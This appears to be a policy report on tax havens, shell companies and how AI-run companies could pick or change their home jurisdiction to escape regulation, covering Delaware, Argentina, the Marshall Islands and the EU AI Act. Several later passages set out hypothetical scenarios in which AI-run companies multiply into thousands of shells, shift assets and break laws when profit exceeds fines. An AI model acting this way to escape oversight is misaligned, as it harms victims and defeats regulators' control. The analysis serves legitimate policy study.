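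Studies of individual firms usually find less profit shifting than studies of whole economies. World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment* offers a partial explanation, based on British tax records. Most firm-level studies include only firms that still report a taxable profit, so they miss firms that have moved all their profit away. In that narrower sample, a tax rise of one percentage point reduces reported profits by 1.3 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent when researchers include every firm.

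Figures from individual companies show that the practice is real, but not how large it is in total. According to a campaign group cited in Leddy's *Disclosures Show US Corporations Cut Tax Bills by Billions Last Year*, 40 American corporations together saved more than $11.5 billion in tax through havens in 2025. The International Tax Observatory, which took over the EU Tax Observatory's work in February 2026, cites confidential data showing that the 314 largest French multinationals shift more than €10 billion of profit out of France each year.

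### Wealth that shows up as a gap in the statistics

Individuals use havens too. They can legally keep money abroad, but most countries require them to declare the income from it. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that households held about $13 trillion in offshore financial centres in 2023, or roughly 10 per cent of world GDP.

Faye and colleagues estimate offshore wealth from a mismatch in official statistics. If a French resident holds American shares in a Swiss bank account, American statisticians record that a foreigner owns the shares. French statisticians do not see them, and Swiss statisticians leave them out because they do not belong to a Swiss resident. Countries therefore report more liabilities than assets in total. Faye and colleagues measure that gap, subtract holdings that governments such as China's do not report, and add an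 estimate for bank deposits. The global total is more reliable than the split between countries, since shell companies hide where many owners live.

The total wealth held offshore has stayed near 10 per cent of world GDP since 2001, but its location has changed. Switzerland's share fell from almost half before the 2008 financial crisis to 22 per cent, while Hong Kong and Britain now have about 20 per cent each. The share held in the United States rose from 2 to 10 per cent.

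### Buying an anonymous company by email

Someone who wants more secrecy can put a shell company between themselves and the account. A shell company has no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account. Many countries let people set one up online within days, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires that the authorities be able to find out who really owns such a company. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that sell shell companies ask customers for identity documents.

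In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether those firms do ask. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to reduce tax, limit liability and keep business confidential, and nearly all asked about the price and the identity documents required. Some emails came from a supposed resident of a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. Others came from a supposed consultant on government contracts in a country known for corruption, or from someone claiming to work for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, which international guidelines treated as a warning sign for terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the versions at random so that differences in the answers would reflect the emails and not the providers.

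Of the providers that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent did not ask for any. The corruption profile made almost no difference to how often providers offered an anonymous company. The terrorism profile lowered the rate from 8.7 to 5.4 per cent of emails. Reminding providers of the rules had no clear effect. When customers offered to pay extra for confidentiality, fewer providers demanded certified documents, but the share offering a fully anonymous company, with no documents required, also fell.

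The least expected result was that providers in offshore centres were the strictest about checking identity. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, calculate that a customer would have to approach, on average, more than 25 providers in offshore centres to get an offer with no identity check, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American providers were among the laxest. In the separate American part of the experiment, 41.5 per cent of those that replied wanted no documents, compared with 16.5 per cent internationally.

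Havens probably became stricter because rich countries pushed them to, including through blacklists, while putting less pressure on themselves. Several places that license company providers and check their files had almost perfect records. The written law was a weaker guide to what providers did, as differences in the law in 2010 accounted for only about a sixth of the variation across jurisdictions.

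When the researchers repeated the experiment ten years later, in 2020 and 2021, a customer needed about 10 approaches worldwide, compared with 11 in the first round. The two lists of providers differed, so the small change means little, but the laws introduced between the two rounds had no visible benefit. Public ownership registers had spread, but nobody verified the entries, and Britain's register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

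An AI agent could send the same emails as the fictitious customers, who did everything in writing, through proxy servers, and never met anyone. But an emailed offer still has to be turned into a company, and the company would be of limited use without a bank account.

### Banks that report to foreign tax offices

Governments made more progress with bank accounts. Until the mid-2010s, a tax office that wanted information from a haven usually had to name a taxpayer and explain its suspicions, which was hard to do when the account was secret.

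The United States changed this with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. Foreign banks must report their American customers' accounts to the American tax authority, and a bank that refuses faces a withholding tax on its American income. Almost all financial institutions agreed because they could not afford the tax. The first reports arrived in 2015.

The OECD then wrote a version for other countries, the Common Reporting Standard. Under it, a bank identifies its foreign customers and reports their balances, interest, dividends and sales proceeds to its own tax authority once a year. That authority passes the information to the country where each customer lives. If the account holder is a company that mostly collects investment income, the bank must also report the people who control it. Most countries began exchanging data in 2017 or 2018, and 125 tax administrations were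 taking part by 2025, according to Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026).

The best evidence on the effects of automatic exchange of bank information comes from Denmark. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) matched about 650,000 foreign bank reports a year to Danish records of income, wealth and money transfers. It compared money that Danes received from their own accounts in havens with money, such as fees or wages, that they received from other people's accounts there. The two moved together from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 countries endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150 per cent relative to the others. Nearly all the increase came from the richest 1 per cent of Danes.

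Boas and colleagues estimate that the untaxed offshore wealth of Danes is about 70 per cent lower than it would have been. Owners brought home about 40 per cent of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and began declaring another 20 per cent. The tax office can now see a further 10 per cent, but has to audit people to collect the tax on it.

The 70 per cent is less certain than the surge in transfers because nobody can directly observe how much would have stayed hidden. However, the researchers' estimate of that amount closely matches an older one based on entirely different data. Denmark also has a well-funded tax authority, and countries with weaker ones may gain less. In *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues found a similar deterrent effect in Norway, where people who became wealthy after the change were much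 less likely to move money to offshore banks.

Despite these measures, offshore wealth is as large relative to the world economy as it was in 2001, but tax offices now seem to know about more of it.

### What still goes unreported

To find missing reports, Boas and colleagues identified Danes who had moved money to or from their own foreign account two years in a row. After allowing for reports that the tax office could not match to a person, they concluded that foreign banks had failed to report about 30 per cent of these customers, who held about 17 per cent of the group's foreign wealth. Even when a report did arrive, Danes failed to declare at least 16 per cent of the offshore income, whereas evasion is below 1 per cent for income that Danish banks and employers report. Danish officials can make a Danish bank correct its reports but have little power over a bank in Singapore.

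Other gaps come from the design of the system. The United States has not joined the common standard, and under FATCA it sends other countries less information than it receives. Earlier research found that some deposits moved to the United States from havens that had joined. The standard also does not cover property. Parrinello cites an estimate that about 9 per cent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or $45 billion, went into British real estate. As of January 2026, 76 countries had committed to a similar system for crypto-assets, with the first exchanges due in 2028.

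According to leaked records, a bank in the Isle of Man did not have to report 81 per cent of the wealth of its clients from countries in the reporting scheme. The duty had passed to funds, trust companies and advisers. Clients controlled some of these, so some clients were in effect reporting on themselves.

Another gap in the standard could apply to an AI-run company without anyone intending it. A company that earns most of its income by selling services counts as an "active" business, so its bank does not have to report its owners. The bank reports the company only to its country of residence, which may be the haven. The bank may know the owner from its money-laundering checks, but the owner's home tax office does not automatically find out.

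Estimates of what remains hidden vary widely. Oxfam's *Panama Papers 10 year anniversary Methodology note* (2026) puts untaxed offshore wealth at $3.55 trillion in 2024. Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) puts undeclared wealth at about $13.6 trillion, which is more than Faye and colleagues' figure for all offshore wealth, declared or not. The network appears to treat the whole gap between the world's assets and liabilities as hidden wealth. That assumption was reasonable when more than 90 per cent of offshore wealth went unreported, but the Danish evidence makes it hard to defend now. Parrinello cites preliminary research in which havens report about 40 per cent less wealth under the common standard than people are estimated to hold there.

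### Collecting the tax that a haven leaves out

Better information does little against profit shifting, because multinationals often do it openly and legally. Gidron and colleagues recount that more than 130 governments therefore agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinationals' profits, wherever the companies book them, and that the European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying it in 2024. The tax covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

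The main tool is a minimum top-up tax, which another country collects when a group has paid less than 15 per cent somewhere. Suppose a group books $100 million of profit in a haven that charges 5 per cent. The haven collects $5 million. The top-up is

*(15% − 5%) × $100 million = $10 million*

The country where the group has its headquarters can collect this first. If it does not, other countries where the group operates can collect it. The haven can also pre-empt them all by charging the $10 million itself. (The actual rules first exempt a small return on payroll and physical assets, so a company with few employees and no buildings of its own gets little relief.)

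| On $100 million of haven profit, $ million | Group pays | Haven collects | Other countries collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Minimum tax, haven still charges 5% | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Minimum tax, haven adds its own top-up | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Once other countries apply the rule, the haven can no longer give this group a 5 per cent rate, whether or not it agrees to the rule. It can only choose between collecting the $10 million itself and leaving it to another country, so it has an obvious reason to collect it.

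The tax reduces the advantage of moving profits but does not end it. If the group's home country charges 25 per cent, booking the $100 million in the haven used to save $20 million and now saves $10 million. How much the tax has reduced profit shifting is not yet known, because Gidron and colleagues' figures stop in 2023, the year before most countries started applying it. The tax was initially forecast to increase corporate tax revenue worldwide by nearly 10 per cent, but the EU Tax Observatory later concluded that a growing list of loopholes had significantly weakened it, according to eucrim's *Research Team Published 2024 Report on Global Tax Evasion*.

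### The exception for American groups

The biggest exception to the global minimum tax came on 5 January 2026, when the OECD announced that the countries in the scheme had accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement for US businesses. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had demanded that the American tax system operate alongside the global one without interference, and that multinationals had complained that compliance cost far more than the tax itself. The stated reason for the arrangement, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

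For financial years starting in 2026 or later, a group with an American parent can opt out of top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits it books outside their borders. It still has to pay top-up taxes that a country charges on profits booked there (EY, 2026). The exemption takes effect in each jurisdiction when that jurisdiction adopts it, and the European Union has confirmed that it applies there. When the OECD announced the deal, the United States was the only country that qualified.

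In the example, an American group with $100 million in the haven still pays $15 million if the haven has its own top-up tax. If the haven has none, France or Japan can no longer collect the missing $10 million. Only the United States can, under its own minimum tax on foreign income, which lets companies partly offset low tax in one country with high tax in another. A haven that dropped its top-up could therefore offer American groups a low rate again, although groups from other countries would then owe the difference elsewhere. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, expects these domestic top-ups to become the main way of enforcing the minimum tax. Enforcement would then depend much more on the havens' own choices than it did under the original design.

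The exempt American multinationals accounted for about 40 per cent of profit shifting worldwide, according to an EU Tax Observatory report from 2023 cited in Agence Europe's *EU Tax Observatory deplores increase in transfer of profits by multinational companies*. But American rules may also discourage some profit shifting. A law passed in 2017 lowered the American corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and created the country's minimum tax on some foreign income. Gidron and colleagues found that the share of American multinationals' foreign profits in havens then fell from more than 50 per cent in 2018 to 41 per cent in 2023. For companies from other countries, it rose from 27 to 31 per cent. The timing is consistent with the law having reduced the use of havens, but five years of data cannot separate the effect of the lower rate from that of the new minimum tax.

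So the participating countries could override Bermuda but not the United States. A similar scheme for AI would face the same problem to a greater degree, because several of the leading AI developers are American.

### Can a safety rule be topped up?

The minimum tax works even when a haven doesn't cooperate, because other countries can measure the advantage the haven gives and take it away. In principle, they could do the same with the savings from lax AI rules. The hypothetical AI-run company that moved abroad and kept all its customers saved $2 million a year in compliance costs and came out $1 million ahead. If its customers' countries charged it that $2 million, it would end up $1 million behind and have no reason to move.

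But the charge would only remove the incentive. France fully recovers $10 million of missing tax by collecting it, whereas collecting $2 million from a company that skipped its safety tests leaves an untested agent in use. A company that chose to pay the charge would in effect be buying permission to skip the tests.

A closer equivalent is to require the missing safeguard itself. Suppose a haven requires an agent's operator to carry $5 million of liability insurance, while the customers' country requires $50 million. That country can demand the other $45 million of cover before the operator sells there, which protects customers as well as if the haven had required the full amount. The same approach could work for tests, records or a named person who can shut the agent down. Port inspectors already do something similar when they apply a treaty to a ship whose flag state never joined it.

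This works less well for outright bans, since one country cannot make up the difference when another has no ban. It also does little about harm that does not involve a sale. An agent in a haven needs no customers in a foreign country to break into a hospital's computers there, and a developer needs none to train a dangerous model and keep it in-house.

Shortfalls in AI safety would also be harder to measure than shortfalls in tax. Tax officials start with audited accounts and an agreed definition of profit, and they still needed years of negotiation to define a shortfall. Safety has no comparable unit, and two countries may disagree about whether a test is missing or just different. The Danish results show that people declare almost all the income that a domestic bank or employer reports for them, but much less of the income that only they know about. A scheme that relied on operators to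 describe their own safeguards would therefore depend on the less reliable kind of reporting.

Finally, the minimum tax works only on large groups that have a parent company or subsidiaries in countries that apply it. A small AI-run company with a single legal entity in a tax haven would fall below the revenue threshold and have no affiliate abroad that could be charged the tax. Other countries would have to act through its customers, its bank or the companies that supply its computing power.

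## How an AI-run company can choose and change its home law

An AI-run company that is too small for the minimum tax still has to register somewhere, and in most of the world its owner can choose where. That choice determines which law governs the company's internal organisation, including whether a human has to take part in running it.

### Leaving a company in the hands of software

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law allowed someone to put a computer program in control of a company. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company that shields its owners, called members, from its debts and lets them write most of its rules in an operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an agreement under which a particular program's output determines what the company does. The founder then resigns. The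 company can still own property and sign contracts, and nobody is left to overrule the program.

The company remains the legal person, but the program exercises the company's rights and could use them to form more companies for other programs. Bayern wrote that anyone who already has legal personhood can grant it.

The founder's resignation is the weakest step because many American states have adopted a uniform act under which an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Two companies that own each other could avoid this problem, since each would be the other's member.

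Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, treated Bayern's idea as a warning in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He used "algorithmic entity" to mean a legal entity that no human controls. The term is narrower than "AI-run company", which also covers companies whose owners watch them closely. He expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because programs don't fear capture and nobody can jail them.

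LoPucki also tested how closely Delaware checks its companies. Delaware requires directors to be human, but he filed the 2016 annual report of a corporation that had no directors. The state accepted the payment and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. Even a human director may not prevent an AI from controlling a company. Some firms hire out "nominee" directors, who lend their names and follow instructions, and a majority shareholder in Delaware can dismiss a disobedient one without notice.

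Other countries make this harder. LoPucki examined company law in eight jurisdictions outside the United States, and all eight required a company to have an owner from the start, though the owner could be another company. Five required the company to act through people. Britain required at least one human director, but two corporate directors could outvote that person. Only Swiss and Chinese law seemed to call for independent judgement from the people a company acts through. Elsewhere, software could in principle hire those people and give them orders.

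### What the home law covers

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company is registered governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. The usual justification is that a company active in many places would otherwise face conflicting demands. If shareholders of a restaurant chain registered in Delaware sue its directors, Delaware law applies, but the chain's kitchens in California must follow California's hygiene rules.

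LoPucki considers the label misleading because the home law also settles who may form a company, what the founder must disclose, how much of that the public can see and how far people must take part in controlling the company. Most companies can treat these rules as formalities, but for a company run by software they decide whether it can exist. In the United States, only a company's home state can dissolve it, however much harm it does in other states.

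The European Court of Justice gave founders even more freedom in its 1999 *Centros* ruling. A company registered in Britain wanted to do all its business through a branch in Denmark without meeting the Danish rule on minimum capital. The Danish authorities refused to register the branch, but the court held that they had to register it, although they could still act against fraud. A company from one member state can therefore operate entirely in another and follow only the company law of the first. Soon afterwards, more than one in ten new companies in Germany was a British limited company, according to research that LoPucki cites.

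Some places limit a company's choice of home law. California, Japan and India have applied parts of their own company law to foreign companies that operate mainly on their territory, and several European countries have required companies to register where they have their head office. LoPucki thinks such rules would hardly affect an algorithmic entity. California's rules cover things such as shareholder meetings and director elections, which matter little in a company whose shareholders and directors, if it has any, follow a program's instructions.

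### Changing the registration

A company can also change its home law later. LoPucki describes four methods, none of which requires moving staff, equipment or servers.

The crudest way for a company to change its home law is an asset sale. The company forms a second company in the new jurisdiction, transfers everything it owns to that company and then dissolves. This works between almost any two places and may leave no public record, but it can trigger taxes, and some contracts are hard to transfer. In a merger, the old company combines with one in the new jurisdiction, if the laws of both places allow it. In a conversion, the company files papers to become a company of the new jurisdiction while remaining the same legal person, so it keeps its contracts and debts.

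The fourth method, which LoPucki calls domestication, is available in Delaware and Nevada. A foreign company becomes a Delaware company without giving up its existing registration, and can later drop either one. An AI-run company in the Cayman Islands could keep a Delaware registration as a backup in case Cayman law became unfavorable.

LoPucki checked whether his eight jurisdictions allowed the first three methods. None offered the fourth.

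| Jurisdiction (2018) | Asset sale | Merger | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | In and out | In and out | In and out |
| Ras Al Khaimah free zone (United Arab Emirates) | In and out | No | No |
| United Kingdom | In and out | In and out, European and treaty countries only | In only, same countries |
| Germany | In and out | In and out, European and treaty countries only | In and out, same countries |
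| India | In and out | In and out, in two steps | In and out, in two steps |
| Switzerland | In and out | In and out | Out only |
| Japan | No | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |

Six of the eight let companies both enter and leave by at least one route. Japan and China did not. LoPucki thinks software could get around this by putting assets into a new company there, or by selling a local company's assets and sending the proceeds abroad.

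He infers that most jurisdictions probably welcome this kind of shopping. Eight places are too few to establish that, particularly since he picked three of them because they are corporate havens. Some of the entries are also out of date. For example, Britain's special route for mergers with European companies closed at the end of 2020, after the country left the European Union. But a company that wants to move needs only a home jurisdiction that lets it leave and one other that will accept it.

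### Competition for charters

Charter competition is rivalry among jurisdictions to have companies register under their law. In 1993 Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called it the "genius of American corporate law". On her account, states that want registration fees must respond to what investors want, so they update their company law quickly as business changes. Investors who dislike a state's law can put their money elsewhere, which gives the state a reason not to favour managers over investors.

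LoPucki starts from the same incentives but is much more pessimistic. He expects competition between governments to end in "no meaningful regulation at all", because companies generally do not want regulation and can choose who regulates them. A government that tightens its rules loses fees, while the companies that leave can continue as before under another government's law.

Much of the disagreement is about who is harmed by lenient law. Romano's argument works well for shareholders, who choose to invest. But a person defrauded by an anonymous shell company never agreed to its home law and has no way to punish the government that chartered it. Her argument is also weaker for many AI-run companies than for the listed companies she had in mind, because when a company has one owner and no outside investors, nobody can demand better law as a condition of investing.

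Even so, LoPucki's prediction goes too far. His own survey found that most of the eight jurisdictions still required a human in some formal role. The experiment by Findley and colleagues found that company providers in offshore centres had become stricter about identity than American ones, probably because rich countries pushed them. But in 2008, as British companies spread in Germany, the German parliament loosened its minimum capital rules by creating a company form that needs only one euro. Competition seems to weaken rules that founders dislike and outsiders do not defend, while rules that powerful foreign governments insist on are more likely to survive.

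LoPucki also weakens his case by conceding that a state can seize a foreign company's local assets and make compliance with its rules a condition of doing business there. (American states have less freedom to do this to each other's companies, because they may not interfere with interstate commerce.) But he points out that governments rarely use these powers to regulate how foreign companies are organised. They usually ask a foreign company only to identify itself, appoint someone to receive court papers and pay a fee.

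From this he concludes that rules against algorithmic control could not work until nearly every jurisdiction adopted them. That does not follow if a country with a large market is willing to use the powers he describes. Port inspectors enforced the shipping treaties before every flag state did, and a country could likewise refuse to let a company trade there unless a person took responsibility for it.

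### Finding the owner

Officials could apply such a condition only if they knew who controlled the company. When LoPucki wrote, Delaware's records on a corporation contained the name of the person who filed the papers, the address of an agent for receiving court documents, a business address and perhaps the name of one officer or director. None of these people had to know who the real owner was.

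Congress tried to fix this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021. The Act required most small companies to tell a Treasury office who owned or controlled them, starting in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury undid most of this change by exempting all companies formed in the United States. Under that rule, only foreign companies that register to do business in an American state have to report, and they do not have to name American owners.

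An AI-run company formed in Delaware can therefore be about as anonymous to the authorities as LoPucki feared. A company from the Marshall Islands has to report its foreign owners if it registers to do business in California, but not if it sells to Californians online without registering.

A stricter reporting law would still not fit a company that software controls. International standards define a "beneficial owner" as the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, and an algorithmic entity has no such person to report. LoPucki saw some advantage in this, because the entity would have to disclose that no human controlled it or name somebody falsely, and investigators say front men usually confess when police confront them.

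### Three offers to AI-run companies

Argentina, Delaware and the Marshall Islands come up most often in the current debate about AI-run companies, but only the Marshall Islands has a law in force, and it covers a slightly different subject.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called for "non-human corporations" run completely by AI agents, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*. His government sent a bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, the bill would let a company do business through AI agents without any employees if it put the word "Automated" in its name. The company would still need at least one shareholder or partner, and one single-member company could own another. Marval mentions no special rule on who pays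 when an agent causes harm, so the usual limits on shareholders' liability would presumably apply.

Two other parts of the bill matter more for regulatory arbitrage. A founder could register a company in Argentina and write bylaws that send its corporate disputes to arbitration under another country's law. The bill would also bar public registries from issuing rules that restrict what the law permits or add conditions to it. If officials later wanted to require every automated company to name a human supervisor, they would probably have to go back to Congress.

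Delaware's proposal is much more detailed. The June draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. Owners could form an AIC only within a supervised trial programme, and it could deal only with other organisations. The programme would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months.

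An AIC would have exactly one member, which could not be another AIC. The member would have to put in at least the minimum cash set by Delaware's Secretary of State, and add more if the company ran short. It would also have to open its records to audit, report harmful incidents and swear that it could terminate the agent. Officials could suspend a test immediately and order the company to dissolve. Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply, but the member could ask a committee to exempt it from other state rules.

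In return, the owner would get stronger protection from liability than an ordinary LLC clearly provides. If the AIC had adequate capital, a court could not make its owner pay for the agent's acts merely because the company was the owner's tool or acted on the owner's behalf. The owner would lose this protection by using the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or by knowingly letting it operate outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, that this protection is the incentive to take part.

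The draft does not ensure that owners are identified. During the trial, only organisations formed in Delaware could apply, but an applicant could be an LLC whose owner appears in no public record. Applicants would have to name a contact person, who need not be the owner, and disclose the legal history of key staff. The committee could demand more information, so identifying the owner would depend largely on how carefully it checked.

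Delaware has a financial interest in attracting AI-run companies. More than two million companies have their legal home there, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. In April, the investor Mark Cuban wrote on social media that some state should let people form a company with an AI agent, and Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied, "On it!" At a June meeting, Delaware's Secretary of State said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to state revenues.

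The federal government may also have a say. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that House Oversight Committee chair James Comer wrote to Meyer in October asking for documents about the proposal.

A 2022 Marshall Islands law lets a decentralized autonomous organization, whose members make decisions through software on a blockchain, register as a limited liability company. The law was not written for AI agents, but an organization that already follows the output of code could give an agent a large role without looking very different to outsiders. The company would still depend on foreign banks.

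| | Argentina | Delaware | Marshall Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Government bill, sent to Congress in May | Draft, expected to reach legislators in 2027 | In force since 2022 |
| What is on offer | Companies that AI agents run without employees | A company with an AI agent as manager, in a temporary trial | Limited liability for blockchain-based organisations |
| Owners | Shareholders or partners; one is enough | Exactly one, a Delaware organisation during the trial | Members, who often vote with digital tokens |
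| Main attraction | Choice of foreign law; weak registries | Stronger liability shield; exemptions from some state rules | Available now |
| Main safeguard | "Automated" in the company's name | Capital, audit and the ability to terminate the agent | None designed for AI agents |

On paper, Delaware's offer is by far the strictest, which does not fit LoPucki's prediction. But the scheme is optional, and the owner of an ordinary Delaware LLC can already let an agent make the daily decisions without meeting any of these conditions. The trial would mostly attract owners willing to be supervised in exchange for the shield, and they are probably not the ones LoPucki was worried about.

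### Thousands of companies at once

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre oppose AI-run companies altogether. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of AI. They call a company run entirely by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel explains that an AI running a company would in effect inherit the rights companies have gained over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections in the United States.

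*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the main scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator goes after one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Each M-corp breaks the law whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, because it has nobody who could go to prison.

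Invented figures show how having many companies can protect a group from regulators. Suppose a group spreads $10 million evenly over 1,000 companies, each of which costs $1,000 to form out of its share. A regulator that wins a case against one company can then collect about $9,000, which is probably less than the case cost. If the regulator shuts down 100 companies a year, the group can replace them for $100,000. Suing the companies one by one won't stop the group, so the regulator has to prove that they belong together or cut off something they all use.

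Creditors can already often undo transfers that a debtor made to cheat them, and LoPucki notes that courts sometimes treat an asset sale as a merger, which can leave the buyer with the seller's debts. But a court can use these remedies only if it knows the two companies are connected, and anonymous ownership hides the connection. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario therefore relies on secrecy as much as on AI. A human fraudster with enough shell companies can already do something similar, though AI would make it far cheaper to run thousands of them.

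Hoel and Aguirre also expect guilt to be hard to prove. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, and the equivalent evidence for an M-corp might lie in millions of pages of an agent's reasoning, possibly in a form that people cannot read. Under Delaware's draft, courts would presume that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that it knew whatever it could work out from its training. Prosecutors elsewhere could not rely on these presumptions unless their own legislatures adopted them.

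A ban on AI personhood would not stop an M-corp, because the company is already a legal person and the AI does not need to be one. Idaho passed such a ban in 2022 and Utah in 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and at least four American states now have one.

Markovic writes that Hoel and Aguirre want every company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction to have a known person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also give each agent a registration number linked to a human supervisor. They have not worked out how far a jurisdiction could impose these rules on companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible person. The trade in nominee directors suggests that many people would do this.

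*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is more reassuring, noting that governments can dissolve the companies they create, so an AI-run company already has an off-switch. But in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, the government that can dissolve the company is in the Marshall Islands, while the victims are in America and Europe. Dissolving a company also does not delete the software that ran it, which could be managing another company the same day.

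### Registration as a way to hold agents to account

Arbel and colleagues look at the same problem and want more AI-run companies, using an owner-linked form they call an "A-corp". An agent that acts without a company can disappear when something goes wrong, and its victim may not be able to tell which of many identical copies was responsible. With an A-corp, it would not matter which copy signed a contract, because the same company would owe the money.

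*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) extends this reasoning to agents that have no owner. An AI system that finds its own funding and pays for its own servers could outlive the person who made it. Maritime law has long allowed a court to arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach and hear a claim against the ship itself. Legal personhood could allow a similar claim against an ownerless agent, but a court would first need to gain control of something the agent values, such as its money or computing power.

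A government could also register agents without giving them companies. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register in which each agent is a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons, so that somebody is always responsible for it. This avoids giving software the rights of a company. But a legal person can be a shell company, so the register would be only as reliable as the information about who owns that company.

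Most of these proposals try to tie an agent to somebody who can be made to pay, so they are closer to Hoel and Aguirre's than the dispute over AI rights suggests. Owners who want to stay hidden will not register voluntarily, so registration can work across borders only if a country requires it of agents that do business there, wherever their companies are formed.

### Whose law applies when an agent causes harm

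A company's place of registration has much less effect on its duties to people outside the company. Courts in the European Union generally decide claims over harm under the law of the country where the damage occurs. American courts usually apply the law of the place of injury or of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. If an agent run by a Marshall Islands company empties a Californian's bank account, a court will probably apply California law, regardless of the company's bylaws.

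Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, Markovic reports. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, such as the defendant's carelessness.

Home law becomes important again if the company cannot pay. In much of Europe and in Delaware's courts, the law of the place of registration decides whether a creditor can collect from the company's owner. Delaware's draft would likewise apply Delaware law to the owner's liability for the AIC's debts, even if another state's law governs the AIC's own liability for harm.

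Suppose a California court orders an AIC to pay a victim $5 million and the AIC has only $500,000. If that was adequate capital when the harm occurred, and the owner had not forfeited the liability shield, the owner would not have to pay the other $4.5 million merely for owning the company. The victim could still sue the owner for the owner's own conduct, such as giving an untested agent access to customers' accounts. AB 316 would help with that claim, because an owner who used the agent could not blame it for the harm.

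## Market access as a way to reach agents based abroad

A country that cannot dissolve a Marshall Islands company, or make it pay a judgment, may still be able to stop its own residents from buying what the company sells. This gives it some power to make foreign businesses follow local rules as a condition of selling there, wherever they are based. Because the rules apply to the sale, a company that moves its registration, staff or servers must still follow them unless it gives up those customers.

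Much of the enforcement can then happen at home. A government can order a local employer to stop using a foreign agent, or an app store to remove one. An EU ban on apps that make fake nude images took effect in December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. The European Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The people behind the apps may be as hard to find as the website operators that San Francisco sued, but regulators can easily locate a company like Google.

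### Whom the AI Act covers

The ban is part of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 2 applies the Act to any "provider" that puts an AI system on the EU market or into service there, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a person or company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The Act also covers foreign providers, and foreign organisations that use an AI system in their work, when the system's output "is used in the Union".

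Suppose a Marshall Islands company has built an AI agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The company runs the agent on servers in Singapore. Whether the Act covers the company depends on where the ranking is used.

| What happens | Is the company covered? |
|---|---|
| A German employer subscribes to the agent | Yes, because the company has put it on the EU market |
| A recruiter in Singapore runs the agent and sends its ranking to a German employer | Probably, because the employer uses the output in the EU |
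| A recruiter in Singapore reads the ranking, then sends the German employer her own recommendation | Unclear, because the company could argue that only a human opinion reached the EU |
| The agent ranks candidates only for employers in Brazil | Probably not, even if some of the candidates are German |

The Act probably covers the second case, but this is not certain because its introductory text is narrower than Article 2. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that the introductory text refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union. A company that never expected the recruiter to have German clients might rely on that wording.

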